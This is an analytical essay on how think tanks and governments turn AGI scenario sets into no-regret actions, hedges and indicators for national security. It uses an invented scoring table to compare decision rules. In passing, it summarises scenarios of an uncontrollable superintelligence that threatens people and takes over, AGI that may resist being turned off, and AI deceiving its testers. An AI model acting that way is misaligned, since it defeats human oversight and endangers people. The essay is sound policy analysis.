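# No-regret actions, hedges and warning indicators in national-security scenarios for AGI

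## AGI, scenario sets and the advice drawn from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. Since 2023, think tanks and governments have been writing scenario sets about it, which are groups of contrasting descriptions of the future meant to be compared. In these scenarios, AGI arrives early or late, in one country or several, and under human control or outside it. The think tanks and governments use the sets to develop advice for defense and intelligence officials. They call some of the recommended actions "no-regret", meaning worth taking whichever future comes about. They also propose hedges against an early arrival, indicators to watch, and plans for a crisis.

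### Who writes the sets

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, began an initiative on the subject in December 2023. Its guiding question is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI, according to *On the Geopolitics of AGI* by RAND researchers Mitre and Predd. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now carries on this work, and its staff have also run hundreds of simulated crises for policymakers, executives and foreign partners. RAND's main scenario set is in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which describes eight futures, revised after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

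The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day meeting in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios the group considered, all set in 2030.

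A third set comes from *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the lead. Each question has two answers, which makes eight combinations, or worlds.

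*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, sets out five futures as a common baseline for every government department. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, sets out another five for testing policy.

### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Definitions of AGI differ slightly. Pavel and colleagues require AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025), by another RAND team, Negele, Juijn and colleagues, requires only that AI match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work, a weaker requirement that it would presumably meet sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a roundtable held in the US Capitol in September 2025, where participants repeatedly called for defining AGI by its underlying capabilities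 and not by any single benchmark or test. One speaker described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by the supply of computing power, and another described it as a system able to "automate the process of automation".

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect it to follow AGI almost immediately. They reason that whoever has one human-level system can run many copies of it in parallel, day and night and at faster than human speed, and put them to work on better AI. For this reason, none of their five scenarios stops at AGI, and three go straight to superintelligence.

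Both terms matter to security officials partly because a spy can steal a trained AI model by copying its model weights, the very large collection of numbers that make up the model. Whoever has the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

By late 2026 the best AI systems outperform experts in some fields and work for long stretches with little supervision. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI models. In March 2024 leading models could complete software tasks of roughly four minutes about half the time, and by February 2026 they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a later METR estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts for most of the speed-up.

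Estimates of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the State of AI Report of October 2026 with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), compares this with the answers of LEAP, a panel of experts and practiced forecasters, whose median date was 2050. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since the LEAP panel had in mind AI that outperforms the top tenth of specialists on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Timing may also explain part of it, since the panel answered in April and May, months before METR published its estimate. After that estimate, Lifland and colleagues all came to think that an AI researcher better than any human one will probably exist at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows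 the work. Earlier, the one among them who expected this soonest had given even odds of it happening before 2029.

The expectation that AGI will arrive within a few years, known as short timelines, has reached the defense press. In November, Croxton (2026) wrote in the Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence could come as early as next year.

### Scenarios and forecasts

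A forecast gives a date or probability for an event, and people can grade it later if the forecaster has defined the event. Benaich publishes such predictions every year. Lee reports that of the ten in the 2025 edition, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. A scenario describes a set of conditions and what would follow from them, without giving a date or probability, so events cannot show it to be wrong in the same way.

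The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five AGI futures. Pavel and colleagues chose theirs for the size of the consequences, not for probability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota even include futures they find implausible. They call the one in which AI progress stalls "highly unrealistic". They also doubt that people could control a superintelligence built within a few years, but two of their scenarios assume that people do. They kept those two because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome, and they think officials should see what it would involve.

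The usual reason for giving an official a document like this instead of a best guess is deep uncertainty. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. AGI meets all three conditions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national-security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, and the foreword to their results concludes that the field cannot agree on how the system works to the point of knowing whether a loss of control over AI would be visible before it mattered. Respectable estimates of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to 2050. Views of a good outcome also differ. Sullivan and Feldman count lasting American advantages over China as part of success, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota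 want nobody to build AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable.

One could object that this gives up on probabilities too soon, because forecasts about AI now have a track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. The forecasters with the best record on geopolitical events underestimated it most. That is a reason to trust the 2050 median less, but officials can't infer from it which date to use instead. A good record on the next year's AI progress is also little evidence that a forecaster can predict how Beijing would behave if an American company announced a superintelligence.

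Planners can also assign probabilities to scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman tell policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, plan mainly for that one, and revise the odds as evidence comes in. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a five percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plans. This is a sound argument for preparing, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on AGI when it must also prepare for pandemics and ordinary wars from the same budget. That amount depends heavily on the probability of AGI.

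### Four forms of advice

In a hypothetical river town, engineers agree that a great flood will come but disagree about the year and the height of the water. They have described several possible floods to the town council, which has to decide what to do.

The town could clear its storm drains. Ordinary rain would then run off faster even if the river stayed within its banks for decades, so in every future the engineers have described, the town would be better off than if it had done nothing. That makes clearing the drains a **no-regret action**. If the engineers add a future of thirty dry years, the money is wasted in that future, and clearing the drains becomes a low-regret action, which loses a little in some futures and gains in the others. Whether an action is no-regret therefore depends on which futures the authors include in the set.

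Writers on AGI often use the term more loosely. The Federation of American Scientists describes no-regrets actions as steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring confident predictions about AI. An action could fit this description and still be no better than doing nothing in some possible futures. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* comes closer to the strict sense, asking which investments would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk appears.

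Suppose most of the council expects the flood in thirty years. Renting pumps this spring is then a **hedge**, because the town pays now for pumps that are worth renting only if the flood comes much sooner than most of the council expects. An official who expects AGI in the 2040s but spends money to be ready for it by 2028 is also hedging.

The gauge upstream is an **indicator**, an observable measurement that gives evidence that one future is more likely than another. If the council has agreed beforehand to evacuate when the gauge reads four meters, that reading is also a trigger. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch the pace of progress at the frontier, the speed at which others reproduce new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. These are indicators but not triggers, because Sullivan and Feldman set no level at which a particular action must begin.

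The evacuation needs a **contingency plan** that settles who gives the order, which buses run, which school opens as a shelter and who pays. In spoken testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND named two cases that call for such plans: a loss of control over an AI system and a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

The council can clear the drains without reading the engineers' descriptions, but it needs some idea of how the flood would build up to choose sensibly where to put a gauge or what reading should trigger an evacuation.

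### Two kinds of danger

The scenarios also differ in where the threat comes from. In a rivalry scenario, the main danger is another state gaining or using advanced AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe one called Hypercompetition. In one version, the American and Chinese governments each control a superintelligence, and neither can be confident of defeating the other without suffering badly itself. The two might settle into a stable standoff, but either could misjudge the other and start a catastrophic war. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this is most likely early on, while the race is still under way.

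In a misalignment scenario, the main danger is an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The same authors' example, Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence), begins with a system that nobody can reliably control. At first it hires, persuades or threatens people to act for it in the physical world, but later it no longer needs them. Officials used to thinking of AI as a weapon, either an enemy's or their own, have to adjust to a case in which "the AI is the enemy".

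Some writers list the dangers of rivalry and misalignment together. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) includes three problems of rivalry, which are sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power and an unstable race between nations. It also includes a misalignment problem, AGI that acts as an independent agent and may resist being turned off, and a problem that fits neither category, amateurs who learn from AI how to make dangerous weapons. Sullivan and Feldman, by contrast, build their eight worlds around competition with China. They discuss loss of control as a risk within several of those worlds, but they would wait until superintelligence looked within reach before adding a separate question about whether it is beneficial or dangerous.

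The two dangers can also make each other worse. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's account of Rogue ASI, careful companies lose to ones that cut corners on safety to win the race, and this competition produces the uncontrolled system. This complicates advice, because a measure that helps a country stay ahead of a rival may also leave it less time to make its own AI safe.

The recommendations differ less than the scenarios do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list separate responses under each scenario, but their top recommendation is that governments start preparing now. The Federation of American Scientists drew its options from panel discussions and later analysis. They include independent testing of AI systems, war games, information-sharing with developers and closer work with allies, and an official could adopt most of them without deciding which future to expect. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for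 the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible national strategies and also ends with a list of "no-regret steps". If officials would get the same advice whichever scenario they read, it is unclear what the scenarios contributed.

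## How a set of scenarios becomes a list of actions

Planners have three main ways to turn a description of the future into advice. They can start from an existing plan and look for what would make it fail, they can test proposed actions against a grid of possible conditions, or they can simulate a crisis and ask officials what they wish they had prepared. Scenarios matter more in some of these methods than in others.

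### Starting from a plan

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Army planners had been extrapolating trends to a most likely future and planning for that. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) consider this sensible when the most likely future has a probability of about 50 percent or more. After the Soviet empire collapsed, no single future seemed that likely, so their method starts from something planners could know, the assumptions behind their existing plans.

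The first of the method's five steps is to list those assumptions and pick out the important ones. Important assumptions are those that would force a significant change in the plan if they proved false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and it had spent a great deal preparing to do so. But its operations would be the same if it fought alone, so the assumption did not count as important. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, and if they didn't, its whole concept of operations was in trouble. RAND found 23 assumptions behind this concept, eight of them unstated. Of the examples Dewar and colleagues print, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

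Next, planners ask which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. The Army's plan covered 25 to 30 years. RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and guessing what the Army now did, after asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. RAND used the questions to identify which changes the experts thought possible, matched those changes with the assumptions, and kept four vulnerable assumptions for the next step.

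The last three steps each produce something an organization can use:

- **Signposts** are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. They are a kind of indicator.
- **Shaping actions** are attempts to keep an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if the planners would welcome that.
- **Hedging actions** prepare the organization for the failure of an assumption. The hosts of a picnic can't shape the weather, but they can put the barbecue under the eaves before it rains.

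In the method that RAND's AGI researchers later borrowed from, scenarios enter mainly at the hedging step. Planners write a short fictional world in which an assumption has failed, work out how the organization would respond, and identify which parts of that response must begin today. Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend writing these scenarios because a vivid world helps people think, but they say the method doesn't strictly require them. Planners can find signposts and shaping actions once they know which assumptions could fail and how.

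Dewar and colleagues illustrate the steps with a story about the oil company Shell, taken from a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field, which made sense only if gas prices stayed where they had been for nearly ten years. Western European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35 percent of their market to the Soviet Union. If relations thawed, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would bring prices down. Shell's planners wrote a scenario for this and identified people whose rise would be a sign of it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and refusing to pay high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. As a shaping action, it began research on a cleaner gasoline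 that it hoped to sell at a higher price even if oil became cheap.

This is a single success recounted afterward, and it doesn't show how often companies have prepared for a thaw that never came. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and their own test is whether planners find it useful.

They also give a rule for deciding which actions can wait. An action can wait if signs that an assumption was failing would come early enough to complete the action in time. If there would be no signs, it can wait if the organization could complete it quickly enough after the failure. Suppose a government needs four years to build a data center that foreign spies can't get into, and expects at most a year's warning of AGI. By this rule it should consider starting now, even if it thinks AGI is probably a long way off.

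The method has several weaknesses, most of which Dewar and colleagues point out. One is that it needs a realistic plan to work on. When RAND applied it to an Army list of desirable modernization projects drawn up without regard to cost, the assumptions it identified were very general, because the list covered almost anything that could happen. Planners' assumptions become visible only after they have had to give something up. A government without a costed plan for AGI would therefore get little out of the method.

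Another weakness is that planners deal with failed assumptions one at a time. M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for ten assumptions. Dewar and colleagues consider only the ten single failures unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. This was probably a reasonable simplification for the Army, but for AGI it could leave out some of the worst cases, such as a rival catching up just as a country's own developers lose control of their systems.

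Shaping actions and hedges can also conflict. For example, someone facing a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, which is a shaping action. Backing away to get a head start is a hedge, but it may provoke an attack. Dewar and colleagues conclude that organizations sometimes have to prepare hedges in secret or delay them until shaping starts to fail.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues name assumption-based planning as an inspiration for their work on AGI. They reviewed what others had written, drafted a few scenarios about whether attempts to govern AGI would succeed, and showed them to their 26 interviewees. The interviewees often asked how many actors would be able to build AGI, and this became one of the two axes of the final set. The other axis is the geopolitical outcome. The interviewees disliked a simple choice between America winning and losing, so Pavel and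 colleagues settled on four outcomes.

| | AGI strengthens the US | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors compete** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

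Each RAND future consists of a short story followed by the assumptions it depends on. For the coalition of democracies to lead, for example, the US has to stay ahead in AI research, its allies have to help keep advanced chips from rivals, and developers have to make AGI reliable. Listing these assumptions resembles the first step of assumption-based planning, except that in Dewar and colleagues' method the assumptions support a plan rather than a story. Shell knew which investment to reconsider if its assumption about gas prices failed. If the allies stop cooperating on chips, a reader of the RAND futures learns that the coalition's lead has become less likely, but usually still has to work out what to do about it. Pavel and colleagues say they offer no specific policy recommendations based on the assumptions, although their conclusion draws three broad implications for policymakers.

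The outcome axis makes it hard to get recommendations from the set in any other way. To test an option, a planner fixes the conditions, imagines carrying out the option, and sees what happens. In this table, the outcome is already part of the scenario's definition. Any policy a planner tries out in The New '90s will end with a stronger United States, because that column contains only futures with that outcome.

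The difficulty is clear in one of the three implications, where Pavel and colleagues call investment in American AI leadership "a foundational strategy across multiple favorable scenarios". But the scenarios favorable to the US are by definition those in which it has come out ahead. Judging whether leadership helps also requires looking for scenarios in which the US leads and things go badly. The set contains one, Mushroom Cloud Computing, in which a growing American lead convinces China that it is about to fall behind permanently, and China may threaten military action against Taiwan.

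Without the outcome axis, the only condition left is the number of actors, and even that depends partly on policy. Export controls on chips, for instance, could reduce the number of actors able to build AGI. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are "not fully independent". The stories also differ in whether AGI is cheap to build, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and whether people can control it. These three conditions are better suited to a test, and a planner could build a new grid from them. The new grid would still omit anything overlooked by the people RAND interviewed, who were mainly experts in AI.

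### Testing options against a grid

Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds are better suited to testing because the three questions behind them are about conditions. The first is whether AI reaches superintelligence or remains "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress runs into limits, at least for a while, and AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. The second is how easily rivals can catch up. Catching up is easy if they can reproduce a breakthrough by stealing model weights or by distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. It is hard if they also need scarce hardware, data and expertise. The third is whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or concentrating on using what exists and copying American advances later.

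Policymakers first define success and choose a base case, the world they think most likely. They check whether each proposed policy makes sense in that world. Next, they consider the worlds in which the United States is most exposed, however unlikely, and look for ways to avoid or soften the worst results. Sullivan and Feldman's example is World One, where superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing. Finally, policymakers hedge by identifying which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse if they turned out to be in a different world, and which would do damage if the base case proved false. The result is a strategy for the base case, adjusted to remain viable in the most difficult worlds, and a plan ready to carry out in each of the eight worlds.

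Asking whether a policy is reversible is a useful addition, since a mistake that officials can undo does less harm than one they can't. Relying on a base case is more doubtful. Suppose an official is 60 percent confident of one answer to each of the three questions and treats the questions as independent. The most likely world then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so the official is planning mainly for a world that probably won't happen. To reach the 50 percent that Dewar and colleagues wanted before planning around a single future, the official would have to be almost 80 percent sure of every answer.

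The three questions aren't independent, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China's decision to depend partly on how Beijing judges the other two. That would make some worlds more likely than this calculation suggests and others less likely. Still, an official who is moderately unsure about all three questions will have a weak base case and will have to rely mostly on hedging. Sullivan and Feldman don't say how much of the budget should go to hedging.

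The worlds also change while officials act in them. Controls on chip exports look more valuable where catching up is hard than where it is easy, but the controls themselves make catching up harder. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would probably start racing overnight. A policy suited to a China that isn't racing would soon have to work against one that is. Officials who judge each policy in one world at a time will miss these changes.

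### Thirty combinations and five scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota started from a larger grid of 30 combinations. They took five possible rates of progress, which lead to anything from a stall to superintelligence by 2030, and combined them with two possibilities for control (people can reliably control advanced AI, or they can't) and three for the number of developers at the frontier (many, a few, or one).

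They cut the 30 combinations to five scenarios, mainly by looking for futures that would raise new and important questions for national security. They preferred extreme cases, which they consider harder to deal with and more neglected. They treated a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly the same, because nobody living through a plateau could be sure that a breakthrough wouldn't end it. They left out every combination that stops at AGI. For slower progress, they kept only versions in which people can control the AI, because control seems more feasible with weaker systems and because reliable systems would spread further, creating more opportunities for misuse. They think the number of superintelligences makes little difference if nobody can control them, so their Rogue ASI scenario covers three combinations.

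Cass-Beggs and da Mota looked across all five scenarios for measures that could reduce the most extreme risks, including measures that are politically impossible today. They then sorted these into two groups. "No regrets" actions would probably be useful in all or several of the scenarios, which is a looser standard than being better than inaction in every scenario. "Necessary bets" address the dangers of one particular scenario. Their summary doesn't give a result for each action in each scenario, so readers can't check the sorting.

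They describe the usual practice as carrying out the no-regrets actions and only preparing the bets. They suggest that it may be necessary to start on both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and because they consider the costs modest compared with the dangers. But if a government does everything on both lists, the sorting no longer helps it choose. Some of the bets also conflict. One bet for a stall in AI progress is to remove regulatory obstacles to adopting AI, while one bet for continued fast progress is to set international limits on how much AI societies adopt.

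### Working backward from a crisis

Planners can also put officials through a simulated AI emergency, record which powers, information or equipment they lacked, and recommend preparing these in advance. This approach fits Chorev and Predd's warning in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that national-security leaders rarely get to choose what to care about. The resulting list depends on the crisis the organizers staged, and something officials badly needed in one exercise may be useless in another.

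### What a robust option has passed

An option is robust if it does acceptably well across a wide range of worlds, but planners can show this only for the worlds they have included. Each added world is another test the option must pass, so removing worlds can make it look more robust but never less. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's grid, the five scenarios fill seven of the 30 cells, and the other 23 contain question marks.

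There is a good argument for reducing the grid to its most extreme scenarios, because a policy that works in those may be safe to rely on in milder ones, just as a bridge that holds the heaviest truck will hold lighter traffic. This seems right for defenses against cyberattack, which are unlikely to do harm if AI turns out weaker than expected. It doesn't hold for measures that are most useful somewhere in the middle of the range.

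One of the empty cells describes AI in 2030 that is roughly as capable as people and that nobody can reliably control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left it empty because they expect this stage to be very short, but it could also be the last stage in which a government is able to act. In the Rogue ASI scenario, they think it is probably too late to stop a system once it can outthink humanity. They include emergency plans to isolate or destroy the data center where such a system is emerging, but they call these a second-best, "last-ditch" alternative to prevention. The same plans would have a much better chance against a system of about human ability, so an official who reads only the five scenarios could easily spend too little on them.

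Cass-Beggs and da Mota's first no-regrets action is to encourage wide adoption of reliable AI tools while keeping unreliable AI out of critical systems. This works well in both of their scenarios without superintelligence, because AI has become much more reliable in them. But the grid has other empty cells, in which AI advances quickly, stops short of AGI and is not reliably controllable. These cells are plausible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite research in which current systems deceived people, and they expect some companies and governments to adopt AI that they know to be unreliable for fear of falling behind. If AI can fool the people who test it, officials may not be able to tell which tools are reliable, and a campaign for adoption could spread the dangerous ones. Whether the action is no-regret therefore depends partly on what would happen in the empty cells.

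Cass-Beggs and da Mota present their set of scenarios as a starting point and invite readers to vary it. Filling in the whole grid would mean judging 20 actions in 30 cells, and many of those 600 judgments would be little better than guesses. RAND's robust decision making uses computer models to test options against far more combinations than a workshop could discuss, though people still have to choose what goes into the models. A small team without such models could take one action that its government is about to fund and search the empty cells for a world in which the action would do harm.

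## Testing whether an action is no-regret

Calling an action "no-regret" could mean that it beats doing nothing in every world a planner thinks of, or that it is the best available option in every one. It could also mean that the action's largest possible regret is small, that it does well enough in most worlds, or that it is cheap. An action can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, an action that does some good in every world meets the first standard, but it is still a poor choice if something else would have done more good for the same money.

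### A term from climate policy

On January 30, 1989, James Baker, the new US secretary of state, gave a speech in favor of "no regrets" action on climate change. The All Our Yesterdays blog post *January 30, 1989* paraphrases this as doing things "that we would do anyway" and that have other benefits. Negotiations on a climate treaty began two years later. European governments wanted specific targets and timetables for cutting carbon dioxide emissions. The United States rejected these and, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, wanted governments to base their actions on policies "useful in their own right". *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991) also presented the administration's proposals as "no regrets" measures.

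In that dispute, "no regrets" described roughly the most that the US government was willing to do. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, reported in 1995 that most countries had significant no-regrets opportunities, but also gave reasons to go further, including risk aversion. Think tanks writing about AGI instead use the term to argue that governments should do at least this much. The old dispute is still relevant to them because an action that fails the no-regret test may be well worth taking.

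*No Regrets Options*, part of an IPCC report, defines no-regret options as emission cuts with negative net costs. A program to insulate houses would qualify if it saved more on heating than it cost. The meaning widened when planners began preparing for the effects of climate change, because they had to consider several possible climates. Hallegatte (2010) points out that designing a building for Cordoba's climate is no harder or more expensive than designing one for Paris's, but that it is much less clear how to design one that can cope with both. The best design also varies greatly with the climate model the architect uses.

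In an earlier article, *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), Hallegatte examined five methods for such cases: choosing no-regret strategies, which "yield benefits even in absence of climate change", favoring reversible options, adding safety margins, relying on softer measures such as long-term planning, and making decisions with shorter horizons. The term "no-regret" already had more than one meaning by the time it reached AGI policy. Hallegatte's 2008 definition mentions only a world without climate change. The World Bank's definition, which IUCN (2022) quotes, is stricter and requires that a measure be justified "under all plausible future scenarios", including one without climate change. Hallegatte's 2010 slides require benefits without climate change and in most climate scenarios. CDKN's *No and low regrets investment options for climate resilience* groups no-regret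 and low-regret options together and describes both as performing well across a range of scenarios.

Business strategists had also adopted the no-regret concept. *Strategy under uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) sorts a company's moves into big bets, options and no-regrets moves. Big bets bring large gains in some scenarios and large losses in others. Options, such as a pilot trial before a product launch, preserve the chance of large gains while limiting losses. No-regrets moves "pay off no matter what happens", and the obvious examples are cutting costs, building skills and gathering intelligence about competitors.

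Courtney and colleagues' method cannot show that an action will pay off "no matter what happens", because they advise managers to develop at most four or five scenarios, covering the probable range of outcomes but not necessarily everything possible. That may be sensible for a company, but national-security officials also have to worry about improbable disasters. Courtney and colleagues also say that when the future is clear enough to forecast, a sound strategy for a company that accepts its industry as it is consists entirely of no-regrets moves. This follows from the definition, since any profitable action passes the test when there is only one scenario.

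### An invented example

The standards are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a government considers three worlds. In the first, AI progress plateaus. In the second, people can control AGI, but a rival state is close behind. In the third, AGI is misaligned.

The government could harden its infrastructure by protecting power grids, data centers and official networks against attack. It could launch a national sprint to build AGI first. It could acquire the legal powers and monitoring equipment needed to pause large training runs at short notice. Or it could do nothing. The scores below are invented. They combine benefits and costs, and doing nothing always scores zero.

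| Option | Plateau | Controllable AGI with a rival | Misaligned AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden infrastructure | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| National sprint | −4 | 10 | −20 |
| Capability to pause | −1 | −3 | 15 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hardening is the only no-regret action in the strict sense, because no other action has a positive score in every column. It is useful even in the plateau scenario, because ordinary criminals still attack power grids. An official can identify hardening as no-regret by knowing only whether each score is above or below zero, which helps when nobody can estimate how large the scores are.

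In decision theory, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Hardening dominates doing nothing, so an official who accepts these scores has no reason to do nothing. But hardening doesn't dominate the sprint, which is best against a rival, or the capability to pause, which is best if AGI is misaligned. An option that was best in every world would be "no-regret" in the literal sense, because nobody who chose it could later wish they had chosen another. Officials could choose it without knowing which world they were in.

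### Measuring regret

Regret is the gap between an option's score in a world and the best score available there. If AGI is misaligned, the best score is 15, so a government that had only hardened its infrastructure would have a regret of 15 − 5 = 10. The same subtraction for every cell gives this table:

| Option | Plateau | Controllable AGI with a rival | Misaligned AGI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
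| Harden infrastructure | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| National sprint | 6 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Capability to pause | 3 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret. Officials using this rule would choose hardening, followed by the capability to pause, and would not need any probabilities. But hardening, the one action that beats doing nothing in every scenario, still carries a regret of 10. The name "no-regret" is therefore misleading, because a government that had secured its power grid but could not stop a dangerous training run would regret not having built the capability to pause.

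Minimax regret also requires more information than the no-regret test. Officials have to compare the size of a loss in one world with the size of a loss in another, and the ranking of actions can depend on that comparison. Suppose an official thinks the invented scores understate the stakes of misaligned AGI and multiplies that column by 1.4. Hardening's largest regret rises to 14, while the capability to pause stays at 13 and now ranks first. An official who thinks misaligned AGI could kill everyone would multiply by far more than 1.4. With any of these multipliers, hardening still beats doing nothing in every world.

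### Good enough, or merely cheap

Officials can also set a minimum standard and accept any option that meets it, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If the standard is a loss of no more than 5 points in any world, every option passes except the sprint. If the standard is a gain of at least 5 points in two of the three worlds, only hardening passes. Officials should state the standard explicitly because it determines which options pass.

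The Federation of American Scientists uses "no-regret" in roughly this sense, as do Cass-Beggs and da Mota. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, are closer to the standard of never losing more than 5 points. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options open.

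Another standard is low cost. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues start from the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research, and they set five criteria for any policy response. One is that the policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. In the invented table, this criterion applies mainly to the plateau, where the capability to pause would meet it because it loses only one point. The other criteria mostly limit side effects, such as slower adoption of existing AI or a new regulator whose powers someone could misuse. Fist and colleagues argue separately, area by area, that their measures would work if the danger turned out to be real. This approach is reasonable as long as readers don't take "low-regret" as evidence that a measure works, since officials could still have a very large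 regret if a low-cost measure failed when the country needed it.

### Adding an option to the list

Now suppose someone adds a full halt to AGI development as an option, with scores of −10, −10 and 20. It scores poorly in two worlds but is the best option if AGI is misaligned. It raises the best score in that world from 15 to 20, so every other option's regret there rises by 5.

Hardening's largest regret rises from 10 to 15. The capability to pause now has a regret of 5 if AGI is misaligned, but its largest regret is still 13, against a rival. Under minimax regret, officials who preferred hardening should now prefer the capability to pause, even though neither measure has become better or worse. Officials following the rule would not choose the halt itself, because its largest regret is 20.

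This well-known objection to minimax regret seems decisive to many people, because it is odd for a choice between two measures to depend on a third that nobody will take. One reply is that considering the halt shows officials how much better they could have done. But this reply works only if some government could have carried out the halt. Otherwise, officials have no reason to regret not choosing it.

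The objection matters for short lists of options because adding an option can raise another's largest regret but never lower it. A think tank that compares three measures will therefore tend to make each look safer than it would in a comparison of twenty. Whoever draws up the list can also change the ranking without changing any scores. What Washington accepts could change within a week of a serious accident, so the belief that it would never accept a halt is a weak reason to leave one out. Analysts who use regret should at least calculate it with and without each disputed option and report whether the ranking changes.

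The no-regret test does not have this problem because it compares each action only with doing nothing, so hardening passes whether or not the halt is on the list. For the same reason, officials can use the test to establish that hardening is better than doing nothing, but not to choose between hardening and the capability to pause.

Probabilities would also remove the dependence on the list. If an official gives each world a probability and averages the scores, the halt has no effect on how hardening compares with the capability to pause. The official may not need precise figures either. Courtney and colleagues advise managers facing the deepest uncertainty to work out what they would have to believe to justify an investment. Let *p*, *r* and *m* be the probabilities of the plateau, the rival and misaligned AGI. The capability to pause has the higher average when

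−*p* − 3*r* + 15*m* > 2*p* + 6*r* + 5*m*, or 10*m* > 3*p* + 9*r*.

If the other two worlds are equally likely, this holds when *m* is above 37.5 percent. Whatever the split between them, hardening is better on average when *m* is below about 23 percent, and the capability to pause is better when *m* is above about 47 percent. Two officials who put *m* at 5 and 20 percent should therefore both choose hardening over the capability to pause. The scores in the table are very uncertain, though, so these thresholds are too.

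### When the money could go elsewhere

So far, doing nothing has scored zero. In practice, a government that doesn't spend money on infrastructure will spend it on something else or keep it for next year, when officials may know more. The opportunity cost of any use of the money is the value of the next best use.

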